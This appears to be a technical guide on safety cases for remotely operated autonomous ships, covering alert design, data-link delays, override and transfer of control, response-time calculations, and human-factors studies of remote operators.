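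To combine alerts, the software has to work out which faults belong together, and it may get this wrong. Suppose an electrical fault stops the steering pump and cuts one of the two data links. An alert that mentioned only the steering would not warn the operator that they could soon lose contact with the ship. The owner should therefore test the alert system with several faults at once.

Bridge alerts conventionally range from cautions, through warnings, to alarms, which need immediate attention. IMO wants designers to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. Anything abnormal that affects more than one ship should be an alarm, which makes sense in an ROC, where one failed connection could cut off several ships. Workstations that show alerts from several ships should be able to group them by ship and pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

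Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts. Other workstations may display them, and the master should always receive them. This restriction prevents someone at another workstation from silencing the steering alarm by mistake, but an alert could go unanswered if the operator has stepped away. For fires, IMO asks for a second alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship if nobody acknowledges the first. An owner could apply the same rule to a steering failure.

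Designers also have to choose how readily the ship raises an alert. Suppose the example ship meets 1,000 other vessels in a year and needs help with ten of them:

| Setting | Real problems that raise an alert | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 9 of 10 | About 50 | 15% |
| More sensitive | 10 of 10 | About 200 | 5% |

The more sensitive setting catches one more real problem but produces about 150 more false alerts. It is safer only if operators still take each alert seriously after so many false ones. A safety case that reports only the share of problems detected omits these false alerts. Missed alerts are harder to count than false ones because they leave no entry in the alert log. To find them, someone has to search recordings of uneventful voyages for moments when the ship should have alerted an operator.

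### Displays that explain the ship's intentions

An operator who receives an alert needs to know what the ship is about to do before deciding whether to intervene. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies from 2015 to March 2025 on how autonomous ships and their displays can make the ship's next actions clear. Operators can take over unnecessarily or at the wrong time, or fail to take over when needed. They may also approve a bad plan because their understanding of the situation is incomplete or the plan confirms what they already believed.

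Researchers have tried several displays. One colours each vessel on the chart on a five-step scale, from no hazard to extreme danger, according to how closely and how soon it will pass. Another uses a bar or a heat map on the chart to show how much safety margin a manoeuvre leaves. Zhang and colleagues also favour displays that show which collision regulation the ship is applying. One of the reviewed studies, which used a simulation with electronic charts, found that a decision-support system should explain how it assessed the situation and make alternative actions easy to carry out.

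The evidence that these displays make ships safer is limited. Explanations improved operators' understanding more consistently than their trust, and one reviewed paper criticised most design guidelines for relying on subjective experience. Higher trust would be a poor goal for a safety case because an operator who trusts a bad plan will let the ship carry it out. Owners would learn more by giving operators both good and bad plans and counting how often they reject the bad ones.

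In a silent failure, a clear explanation could be misleading. If the software has missed a kayak, the display can show sensible reasons for a route that runs over it. Marking every detected object on the live camera picture would help more, because a kayak without a marker would stand out.

Small differences in what operators see can change what they do. Zhang and colleagues describe a bridge simulator study that compared radar alone with radar plus a narrow-view camera. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. Response times measured with one set of screens may therefore not apply after the ROC installs new ones.

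This also complicates Zhang and colleagues' main proposal, a display that adjusts how much it explains and when, based on the risk, the quality of the data link and signs of the operator's workload. The display could spare a busy operator unnecessary detail. But two operators might see different screens in the same emergency, and the owner would need evidence for each version.

### Delay, capacity and outages

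IMO asks owners to set requirements for the data link in each phase of the voyage and to monitor its performance. The Code sets no maximum delay or minimum capacity, but the record attached to the ROC's certificate must state the performance that the flag State accepted.

Far from shore, ships depend on satellites. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 78,000 kilometres up and back down, and *Maritime Communications (2022)* puts the resulting delay at 240 milliseconds or more. An order and its confirmation each make this journey, so the operator waits about half a second for a response.

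Satellites in low orbits are much faster. Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026), in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*, measured the performance of Starlink, a low-orbit network, on two voyages:

| | *Utopia of the Seas* | *Silver Muse* |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage | Bahamas, December 2025 | Adriatic, July 2026 |
| Hours measured | 83.5 | 131.7 |
| Median delay to the ground gateway and back | 21 ms | 18–19 ms |
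| Outages | 44 | 364 |
| Outages per hour | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Outages caused by an obstructed view of the sky | 0 | 84 |

Most outages lasted about a second or less, which hardly matters to an operator supervising a ship offshore. Outages in port are more of a concern. Most of the 84 obstructed outages happened while *Silver Muse* was berthed at Dubrovnik, next to a bridge that probably blocked part of the sky, and one series there lasted about six seconds. The example ship, approaching a harbour at 6 knots, would move about 18 metres in that time with nobody steering it.

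The satellite connection is only part of a control link's path, so the owner should measure the link's delay from the operator's desk to the rudder. On *Utopia of the Seas*, 5% of the measurements from a passenger's device took longer than 110 milliseconds, possibly because the ship's Wi-Fi was crowded. The internet address of the passengers' connection also changed during both voyages. On *Silver Muse*, one change came about an hour after the ship berthed in Bari, when the network switched to a different gateway. A control link would have to keep working through such changes without help.

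The 215 hours of measurements on two ships show little about rare events, but an hour-long outage once a year could matter more to the safety case than hundreds of one-second gaps. A spare terminal would not necessarily prevent such an outage. Zhao and colleagues point out that passengers can stay connected when one terminal loses its signal, because the ship has several. But the bridge could block the signal to two terminals on the same mast, and a fault in the satellite network could disable both. Near the coast, a cellular link would be a better backup.

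Tests with road vehicles give a rough idea of cellular delays. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation (2026)* reports a median end-to-end delay of 498 milliseconds over a 5G network with a stationary vehicle. According to *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks (2025)*, people can generally steer a road vehicle remotely when its sensor data reach them within 100 milliseconds, but find it nearly impossible above 500 milliseconds. A ship responds to steering much more slowly than a car, so operators can probably tolerate longer delays, but only trials with the actual ship can establish how long.

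Orders need very little data link capacity. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* puts commands to a road vehicle at 0.3 megabits per second, far less than its sensor data need. IMO asks owners to rank the kinds of data in advance so that the most important get through when capacity falls. The example ship might put stop orders and alerts first, then position and machinery readings, then video. Without video, the operator could still order the ship to stop but might not be able to tell whether another vessel was close behind it.

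Links can fail silently too. If the video freezes while the sea is calm and empty, the operator may not notice for minutes. IMO wants operators to know the status of the connection at all times. Each picture should therefore carry a time stamp, and the display should clearly show when the data are out of date.

### A compromised control centre

IMO requires the link to protect data from alteration and to confirm that they come from an authorised source. This should stop an outsider from impersonating the ROC, but it does not stop an intruder who has taken over the ROC's own computers, because the intruder's orders carry the right credentials.

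For a security breach at a remote operations centre (ROC), Chapter 12 of the Code calls for early detection and a separate mechanism that safely shuts down the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state until it can connect to a secure ROC, unless another location can take control. The compromised centre is not allowed to reconnect until someone has confirmed that it is secure.

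The safety case must show that the shutdown works without the compromised centre's cooperation. On the example ship, security staff in another building could send the shutdown command over a different network. That command would also be an attractive target, because anyone able to send it could leave the ship without an operator.

The ship could also reject orders that would put it in danger, such as a course into shallow water. This would limit what an intruder could do, but masters sometimes deliberately run a damaged ship aground to keep it from sinking. The owner could allow such an order only if a second location confirms it, though this would cause some delay in a real emergency.

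### Override

The override for the navigation system has to work immediately, and IMO also wants it to be simple to operate and independent of the systems it controls. On the example ship, a stop order should therefore go from the radio to the engine controls without passing through the navigation computer. If the stop button on the operator's screen only sent a request to that computer, it would fail when the computer froze, and tests run with the computer working would not reveal the problem.

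Some interventions cannot be independent of the navigation system. When the operator approves a new route, for example, that system has to carry it out. The approval can still count in the safety case as a response to heavy traffic ahead, but not to a fault in the navigation system.

Operators also need to know whether the ship has carried out an order. An "order sent" message shows only that the order left the ROC. After an order to slow down, the operator should be able to see the propeller slow and the ship's speed fall. Otherwise, they may waste time repeating the order. Orders that arrive late can also be dangerous. If the link drops for 40 seconds just as the operator orders a turn, another vessel may have moved into the way by the time the order arrives. Giving each order an expiry time would allow the ship to discard any that arrive too late.

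The ship's systems could also undo an override. For instance, after the operator turns to avoid the dredger, the route-following software might steer back towards it. IMO asks for navigation systems that coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands. When someone activates an emergency alarm, designated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

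### Transfer of control

Control may pass from one workstation to another, or from the ROC to a standby centre. IMO allows only one location to have control at a time, and both the ROC and the ship should clearly indicate which location that is. The locations have to share all necessary information, and the ship should remain under control throughout the transfer.

A planned transfer can meet these conditions fairly easily. The standby centre receives the route, the open alerts and any orders still in progress, and its operator confirms readiness. The ship then switches control and notifies both centres. If the link fails before the switch, control stays with the original centre.

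Transferring control is harder in an emergency because the first centre may be unable to hand over. IMO also expects safe transfer during a failure at the ROC, so the standby centre must be able to take control without the first centre's consent. The ship then has to ignore the first centre when it comes back online, or two operators could give conflicting orders. An intruder could exploit this ability to take control, so the owner has to decide who may authorise a takeover and how the ship verifies their identity. A good test would disconnect the first centre halfway through a transfer and reconnect it after the standby centre has taken over.

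The standby centre also needs its own certificate for the ship, and the ship's records must list it as an approved ROC.

Switching the controls may take a second, but the new operator will take much longer to understand the situation. When command passes to another master, IMO requires that person to have enough time to establish situational awareness and get to know the ship and the ROC before assuming responsibility. After a sudden evacuation, there may be nobody to brief the new master. If the master at the standby centre needs ten minutes to get ready, the example ship will travel two nautical miles first, and its onboard systems have to keep it safe without help.

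## Time available and time needed for an intervention

An intervention that comes too late fails, even if every alert and order gets through. The time available must therefore exceed the time needed by a margin in every condition the operational envelope allows. An owner who can show this for clear weather but not for heavy rain must either exclude heavy rain from the envelope or show that the ship stays safe in heavy rain without an operator.

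In paragraph II/8.7.4 of the MASS Code, IMO asks for operators to have "ample time" to take over, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds or minutes, whereas some rules for nuclear plants do. A single number would suit ships badly, because the same operator might have 45 minutes in one encounter and one minute in another. Without a number, the owner and the flag State have to agree on what "ample" means, and an owner might be tempted to call any margin ample.

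### An oncoming ship

When two ships approach each other, the time available follows from two distances and a speed:

Time available = (range at the alert − range at which the last effective manoeuvre must start) ÷ closing speed

Suppose the example ship, at 12 knots, meets another ship coming straight towards it at 15 knots. The closing speed is 27 knots, so the gap shrinks by a nautical mile every 133 seconds. The collision regulations require both ships to turn to starboard, but the other ship has not turned and the software cannot tell what it will do, so it alerts the operator. A turn prevents the collision only if it starts while the ships are at least one mile apart. (These figures, and all others below without a named source, are illustrative.)

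The operator cannot use the last mile before the ships meet. An alert at four miles therefore leaves the time it takes to close three miles, which is 400 seconds, while an alert at two miles leaves only 133 seconds. Halving the alert range cuts the time available by two-thirds.

The time needed is the sum of several steps:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 20 |
| Reach the console | 30 |
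| Understand the situation | 120 |
| Decide what to do | 30 |
| Send the order over the link to the ship's controls | 10 |
| **Total** | **210** |

The table omits the time the ship takes to turn because the one-mile limit already allows for it. An owner who left turning time out of both the table and the limit would overstate the margin. An alert at four miles leaves the operator 190 seconds to spare, but with an alert at two miles the order arrives 77 seconds too late. The operator spends more than half of the 210 seconds understanding the situation, so doubling the speed of the data link would make almost no difference.

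### Response times and deadlines

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, use the same comparison to describe how a ship divides work between people and automation. They define two times:

- The **maximum response time** (T_MR) is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, gain situational awareness and be ready to act.
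- The **response deadline** (T_DL) is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself.

Safe operation requires T_DL > T_MR, so the slowest operator has to be faster than the earliest deadline.

The definitions do not quite match the time needed and the time available. T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, so the owner has to add the time the order takes to reach the ship. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) ends the deadline when the automation must start a fallback, which may be earlier than the last moment at which the operator could manoeuvre. If the example ship had to begin its own emergency turn at 1.5 miles, an operator alerted at four miles would have 333 seconds instead of 400. The shorter time is worth accepting in the safety case, because the ship would then start a fallback instead of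 colliding if the operator were late.

To calculate the deadline, Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe the ship's situation as a set of states. In their example, a ship following its planned track moves between three states according to the visibility, how close another vessel will pass and how soon. The fallback is a full stop. Each change of state takes some minimum time, and the designer adds up these times along every path that ends in a fallback. The shortest total is the deadline:

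T_DL = the minimum, over all paths to a fallback, of the summed transition times

On the example ship, an approaching vessel might force a fallback after 400 seconds at the earliest, and thickening fog after 240, so the deadline would be the shorter time, 240 seconds.

The ship's other functions also have deadlines, and Rødseth and colleagues take the shortest one as the deadline for the whole ship. The example ship might be able to navigate safely for another 40 minutes but have a failing cooling pump that will stop the engine in six. The operator then has six minutes to intervene. A safety case that covered only collisions would omit this deadline.

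### Constrained autonomy

This calculation does not work if nobody knows how long the software can handle a situation. A program that plans a path through crossing traffic might find a safe route, or it might determine after three minutes that none exists. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that the designer either set a fixed time after which the software must alert the operator, or give the operator responsibility for that situation from the start. Every situation left to the software then has a known deadline.

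Rødseth calls this constrained autonomy. He proposed it in *Defining ship autonomy by characteristic factors* and argued there that it could also make autonomous functions simpler to test. *Levels of autonomy for ships* (2022) concludes that the term is more relevant to today's ships than full autonomy.

*A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) explains the idea with an ordinary autopilot. On an empty sea, the autopilot is autonomous if the operator knows that the ship cannot hit anything for long enough. Among obstacles, the same autopilot is only automatic, because someone has to keep checking that it is still safe to use. If the designer connects it to a radar that warns of danger early enough, it is autonomous again until the alert sounds.

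A ship that follows this principle has to alert its operator before it reaches the edge of its operational design domain. If the example ship's cameras need two miles of visibility, the ship might alert the operator when visibility falls below three miles. Rødseth and Wennersberg call the smaller range of conditions, here visibility of at least three miles, the constrained autonomy domain. How much smaller it has to be depends on how fast conditions can change. If fog closes in within a minute, the operator has hardly any time to respond, whatever threshold the designer chooses.

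### Leaving the console

When the deadline is far off, the operator can leave the console for a known period, and the ship can call them back in time. Rødseth and colleagues call this mode autonomous control. If the situation gets too difficult, the ship requests an intervention and keeps steering while it waits. If the deadline passes without an answer, it enters a fallback state.

Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer this to having one person continuously watch one ship on which nothing happens most of the time, because people lose situational awareness when they are out of the loop. But if the ship cannot calculate its deadline, the operator has to stay attentive and judge when a short absence is safe.

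How far away the operator can go depends on how long they would take to return and understand the situation. Two of the papers give rough figures:

| Operator's situation | Fjørtoft and Rødseth | Rødseth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the ship | Under 10 seconds | About zero |
| Awake but busy with another task | Under 2 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Elsewhere, possibly asleep | Under 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |

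None of these figures should be used as evidence in a safety case, because the papers present them as indications and their estimates for a sleeping crew differ by a factor of two. Rødseth and Wennersberg also think that an operator in an ROC very likely needs less than a minute. They infer this partly from experiments with car drivers, in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, although they acknowledge that gaining situational awareness works differently on a ship. For the example ship, an operator who needs one minute can respond to an alert at two miles with time to spare, while one who needs 210 seconds cannot, so response times have to be measured.

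*Learning to Swim* (2021) describes B0 | BZERO, a project to let the bridge of a crewed ship run for eight hours without a watch. Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest that a 20-minute deadline, long enough to wake a sleeping crew, may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

The formula gives the range at which the radar would have to detect other ships. In 20 minutes, the example ship and an oncoming 15-knot ship come nine miles closer. With one mile left for the manoeuvre, the radar has to detect the other ship at ten miles. A container ship at 25 knots would have to be detected at more than 13 miles. A small boat coming the other way at 5 knots would have to be detected at nearly seven. That may be harder, because a wooden hull reflects radar poorly, so the small boat could be the bigger problem for an unwatched ship. Sleep is an unlikely option for remote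 operators anyway, since IMO wants an appropriate and effective watch. It is more realistic for the operator to work on another ship while the deadline is distant.

The method's main weakness is that the deadline depends on what other people do. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally impossible to know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. If a ferry is due to pass two miles away, the operator has no deadline until the ferry turns towards the example ship, and may then have only a few minutes to intervene.

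A cautious designer could assume that any vessel might turn towards the ship at any time. The operator would then have less than 400 seconds to respond to any 15-knot vessel within four miles. Busy coastal waters would nearly always contain such a vessel, so the operator could never leave their station. A less cautious designer could assume that ferries keep to their routes, but would need traffic records to show how often they deviate. The safety case should state which assumption it uses, because the calculated deadline may depend more on that assumption than on radar quality.

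### Why averages mislead

The condition T_DL > T_MR requires a maximum response time, but human response times have no upper limit. Most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow. A lognormal distribution has this shape, with no response times below zero and slow responses further from the median than fast ones.

Suppose the example ship's operators have a median response time of 210 seconds, and the logarithm of their response times has a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of responses then take between 127 and 346 seconds. The share that comes too late is

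P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ 210) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For the alert at four miles, ln(400 ÷ 210) ÷ 0.5 is 1.29, and about 10% of interventions miss the deadline. For the alert at two miles the result is −0.91, and about 82% miss it.

An owner who compared the 400 seconds available with the median of 210 would overestimate the safety margin, because one intervention in ten would still be too late. If the ship needed help with ten encounters a year, about one intervention a year would be late. Similarly, the safety case for the steering failure used earlier claimed that operators need at most four minutes, but with this distribution about 40% of responses would take longer than that, and about 5% would take longer than the eight minutes available.

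The owner therefore has to decide what share of interventions must be in time, and work back to the alert range:

| Share in time | Time available must be at least | Alert range for a 15-knot oncoming ship |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 210 seconds | 2.6 miles |
| 90% | 399 seconds | 4.0 miles |
| 95% | 478 seconds | 4.6 miles |
| 99% | 672 seconds | 6.0 miles |
| 99.9% | 985 seconds | 8.4 miles |

The owner could give "ample time" a meaning that the flag State can check by claiming, for example, that the time available is long enough for 99% of measured responses in every part of the envelope. The right percentage depends on what the ship does when a response takes too long. 95% might be enough if the ship then stops safely by itself, but even 99.9% might be too low if it collides.

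The share of interventions that miss the 400-second deadline depends on the spread of response times as well as the median. With the same median but a standard deviation of 0.3, about 2% would miss it. With a standard deviation of 0.7, about 18% would. The flag State therefore needs test reports that give the spread as well as the average response time.

Adding up typical times for each step of an intervention tends to underestimate the total, because each step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. The steps also may not be independent, since a tired operator who is slow to notice an alert will probably be slow to understand it too.

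The lognormal curve is an assumption, and it is unreliable for long response times because it leaves out cases where nobody responds, such as when the operator has fallen ill or everyone has left the building. If nobody responded to one alert in 200, the failure rate could not fall below 0.5%, however early the alert came.

### What brings the deadline forward

Comparisons between ships and cars can make the time available look longer than it is. *Who will be first* (Rødseth, 2022) lists an obstacle detection range of 50 metres and a reaction time of 2 seconds for cars, against 6,000 metres and 12 minutes for ships. A ship covers 6,000 metres in 12 minutes at about 16 knots, so the 12-minute reaction time fits a stationary obstacle and an operator who can act at the last second. If the obstacle is a 15-knot ship coming towards the example ship, and the last manoeuvre has to start at one mile,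 the same detection range leaves about five minutes.

Small changes to the encounter have large effects. Each row below changes one thing about the alert at four miles:

| Change | Time available | Interventions too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 seconds | 10% |
| The other ship is doing 25 knots | 292 seconds | 26% |
| The software takes two minutes to recognise the problem | 280 seconds | 28% |
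| The last manoeuvre must start at two miles | 267 seconds | 32% |
| Rain hides the other ship until it is two miles away | 133 seconds | 82% |
| A headland hides the other ship until it is 1.5 miles away | 67 seconds | 99% |

A heavily loaded ship takes longer to stop, so the last manoeuvre may have to start earlier. Narrow waters can have the same effect. If there is a sandbank to starboard, the example ship cannot turn away and has to slow down instead, which takes more distance. The one-mile limit therefore has to be based on trials with the ship loaded as it will be in service, and on the chart of each stretch of the route.

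Other traffic can also rule out some manoeuvres. A turn that avoids the oncoming ship might put the example ship in the path of a third vessel, so the last safe moment to intervene may come before the traffic gets too dense. IMO asks for timely decisions to alter course or speed, and says that avoiding one collision should not create another situation with intolerable risk. The calculation for a single oncoming ship covers only part of what IMO asks for.

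A ship's delay in detecting that it needs help is easy to overlook because simulator sessions that begin with the alert leave it out. The ship might detect another vessel at four miles, try for two minutes to classify it, and sound the alert when the vessel is 3.1 miles away. The owner should therefore measure the time available from the actual alert in recorded voyages or sea trials, instead of calculating it from the detection range in the radar manual.

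Bad weather often reduces the time available and increases the time needed. Suppose rain delays the alert until a range of three miles and blurs the camera picture, so that the operator needs another minute to understand the situation. The time available falls to 267 seconds, while the median time needed rises to 270. About half of the interventions would be too late, although neither change looks disastrous by itself. An owner who tested the radar in rain but the operators in clear weather would miss this combined effect.

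### What a designer can change

The same calculation shows how much different improvements would help. Each row starts from the alert at four miles:

| Change | Median time needed | Time available | Interventions too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 seconds | 400 seconds | 10% |
| Alert at five miles | 210 seconds | 533 seconds | 3% |
| Own ship already at 6 knots | 210 seconds | 514 seconds | 4% |
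| Operator always at the console | 180 seconds | 400 seconds | 6% |
| Display that halves the time to understand | 150 seconds | 400 seconds | 2% |

An earlier alert helps a lot, but many encounters at five miles would still resolve without intervention, so operators would get more unnecessary alerts. Basing the alert on time instead of distance would avoid some of these. An alert at a fixed range of four miles gives the operator 400 seconds with the oncoming ship, but 45 minutes when the example ship is overtaking a vessel doing 8 knots. An alert always raised 672 seconds before the last manoeuvre would come at six miles with the oncoming ship and at 1.75 miles when overtaking.

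Lower speed helps less with an oncoming ship than with a fixed hazard. Halving the example ship's speed gives the operator only 29% more time, because the oncoming ship is still doing 15 knots. Slow ships may also respond less well to the rudder, so the last manoeuvre might have to start earlier. As a compromise, the ship could slow down automatically when it raises the alert. This would gain less time than the table shows, because a cargo ship takes a while to lose speed. Fjørtoft and Rødseth ask how automation could take a first action of this kind when the operator cannot be ready in time.

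Keeping someone at the console saves the 30 seconds it takes to get there. The larger saving would come if that person had been following the traffic and needed only one minute to understand the problem. The median time needed would then fall to 120 seconds, and fewer than 1% of interventions would miss the 400-second deadline, but about 42% would still miss the 133-second one. A continuously manned console does not make up for an alert that comes as late as two miles, and the person at it may not have been following the traffic.

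Better displays could save some of the same time without requiring constant attention. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* examines how interface design could help an operator who monitors several ships to understand the situation quickly when something unexpected happens. This is a concept paper, so an owner would still have to measure how much time a design saves. Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe a status summary with the same purpose. The ship sends one overall status, set by its worst-performing group of functions, and gives details only of what is abnormal, so the operator can find the faulty system without searching through normal readings.

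If these changes together do not leave enough time, the owner has to narrow the envelope. IMO's examples of limits include a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. The example ship's envelope might exclude autonomous passages whenever rain cuts the radar's reliable range below six miles, the range at which 99% of interventions would be in time.

The headland is the most difficult case. With 67 seconds available, neither a better display nor an operator at the console would be enough, and slowing to 6 knots would add only 19 seconds. The owner could ask for data from a shore radar that covers the far side. Fjørtoft and Rødseth note that sensors along the fairway can also help to calculate the deadline. If the radar showed the other ship at four miles, the operator would have 400 seconds again. Without such a radar, the ship should take a route further out, where the headland doesn't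 block its sensors.

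## What studies show about remote operators

The 210 seconds that the example ship's operator needs is an invented figure. To replace it, the owner has to know how real people perform in a control room. A safety case that credits a remote operator usually makes six assumptions about that person:

1. The operator is at the console or can reach it in time.
2. The operator is alert, even after hours in which nothing has happened.
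3. The operator is competent to handle this ship from ashore.
4. The operator regains situational awareness quickly after an alert.
5. The operator is willing to override the ship when it is wrong.
6. The operator is not busy with another ship.

Rosters and door logs can support much of the first assumption, although an operator ashore can help only while the data link works. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied the remote navigation of inland vessels and concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as holding its position by itself. The other five assumptions are harder to support, and the evidence comes mostly from small experiments, surveys and interviews.

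### Ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The best known is that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people for whatever the automation cannot do. The better the automation works, the less practice those people get. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, applies this to the ROC, where an alarm may suddenly call an operator to a ship after a long idle period.

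Remote operators can perform poorly for several reasons, which need different remedies. The first is loss of vigilance. People are bad at monitoring automation that works well, and Porathe notes that boredom already contributes to accidents. Shorter watches and more varied work should help.

Being out of the loop is a separate problem from fatigue. Even a rested operator needs time to catch up after twenty minutes on another task, because they no longer know where the nearby ships are or what the software is doing. Until they catch up, they may miss a problem, misread it or act too late.

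Operators lose their ship-handling skills over months. Porathe doubts that operators who have long since lost them could take full manual control. He suggests that they instead give the ship a heading and speed, or drag waypoints on a chart, which takes less practice. A safety case could then claim less for the operator's intervention, because the ship still needs working software to carry out these orders.

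Over-trust develops when a system has been right for so long that people stop checking it. A remote operator also lacks the bodily sense of the ship. An officer on the bridge feels the hull slam into a wave and hears the engine labour, often before any instrument shows a problem. Seafarers call this ship sense, and more cameras would replace only part of it. *Regulatory Requirements on the Competence of Remote Operator* treats ship sense as something an operator needs for situational awareness, separately from the bridge equipment.

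Automation can surprise qualified crew even when they are aboard the ship. On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was sailing along the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. Between five and nine in the morning, staff in the engine control room acknowledged 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm close to land, the automation shut down the diesel generators to protect them, and the ship lost all propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the first generator.

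Porathe based this account on an interim investigation report, a report by the civil protection authority and press coverage, so he presents it as a probable scenario. He presumes the crew did not realise that the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. After eighteen alarms that cleared by themselves, an operator could easily disregard the nineteenth. The automation also did not let anyone postpone the shutdown until the ship reached sheltered water, half an hour away. An owner who relies on an operator to override such a shutdown has to show that the operator will know about it beforehand.

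### Alertness

The most direct test of several assumptions at once comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put 32 people in charge of simulated ships. Some were navigators and others were video gamers. Each person carried out two interventions. In the first, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the second, the operator had to detect the event and take over. The researchers varied five conditions:

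| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with little time |
| Decision-support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

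The result in the second row is less reassuring than it looks, because 30 minutes is a small part of a watch and people who volunteer for an experiment expect something to happen. The operator of the example ship might sit through several weeks of quiet nights before the steering fails. A better test would present an unannounced failure near the end of an ordinary night watch, but such tests are rare because they are inconvenient to arrange.

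The experiment's short time windows also limit what the owner can conclude from it. They are much closer to the case where a headland hides another ship until 67 seconds remain than to the one where the alert comes 400 seconds before the last manoeuvre. Every participant did the handover before the takeover, so practice may have helped them with the takeover.

The experiment had 32 participants and five conditions with two settings each, which make 32 combinations. With so few people, it could hardly establish how the conditions interact, for example whether boredom matters more with three ships than with one. A preprint of the study, also titled *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, reported one such interaction, that skill influenced performance in combination with multitasking, while the published version emphasises that neither group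 excelled.

### Regaining situational awareness

Crewed ships offer some evidence on how long a person needs to understand a situation before taking control. When the officer on watch has a problem, they call the master, who may be asleep or doing paperwork and has to work out what is happening. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used this handover as a stand-in for a takeover from an autonomous ship and surveyed 47 master mariners.

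On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to decide. In routine situations they needed 6.1 minutes. The longest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. The masters also described particular events:

| Event | Average time to respond | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
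| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The masters took about as long to respond to stressful calls as to other calls, although the stressful ones left them less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and find out how urgent it is when they arrive. The masters' experience was almost uncorrelated with the times they reported (−0.007).

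The emergency average of 2.9 minutes (174 seconds) is fairly close to the 210 seconds assumed for the example ship, but that does not validate the assumption. The masters reported these times from memory, and people who remember an emergency have usually survived it without disaster. They also had to walk to the bridge, whereas a remote operator probably sits near the console and should be faster.

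A master called to the bridge has to walk there, but finds a colleague who can explain the situation. In the most stressful events, masters rated this briefing effective in 27 of 37 cases. They rated the bridge's automatic messages and alarms effective in 18 cases and ineffective in 11. A remote operator who takes over from software gets the alarms but has no colleague to explain the situation, so the owner cannot adapt the masters' answers to remote operators simply by subtracting the walking time.

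In the survey, none of the masters mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons for a call. Fire came up only when the researchers asked about the masters' most stressful experience. An owner who asks experienced officers what normally goes wrong may therefore get an incomplete list of hazards.

Simulators allow closer measurement. Researchers often stop the simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask participants where the other ships are and what they will do next. Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues applied this method to remote operators in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes its use with nautical students and licensed navigators. The method measures what people know at one moment, so an owner would still have to find out how quickly they learned it and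 whether they would act on it.

Showing operators the software's reasoning can improve their understanding but slow them down. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the displays showed four amounts of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs.

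Displaying more information improved the navigators' situational awareness without increasing their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. Complex traffic slowed them down however much information the display showed. The researchers advise caution about using these displays when time is short.

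If the extra reading added 30 seconds on the example ship, the median time needed would rise from 210 to 240 seconds. With 400 seconds available and the same spread as before, the share of interventions that come too late would rise from 10% to about 15%. The display would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough wrong decisions. This experiment cannot show whether it would, because the navigators interpreted displays and did not have to rescue a ship.

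The finding on workload may not hold for other displays either. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews experiments in several fields, with mixed results. In one experiment, participants looked at the display for longer when it showed more information. In another, participants reported a higher workload, apparently because they had more text to read. Other experiments found no difference in workload, or a lower one.

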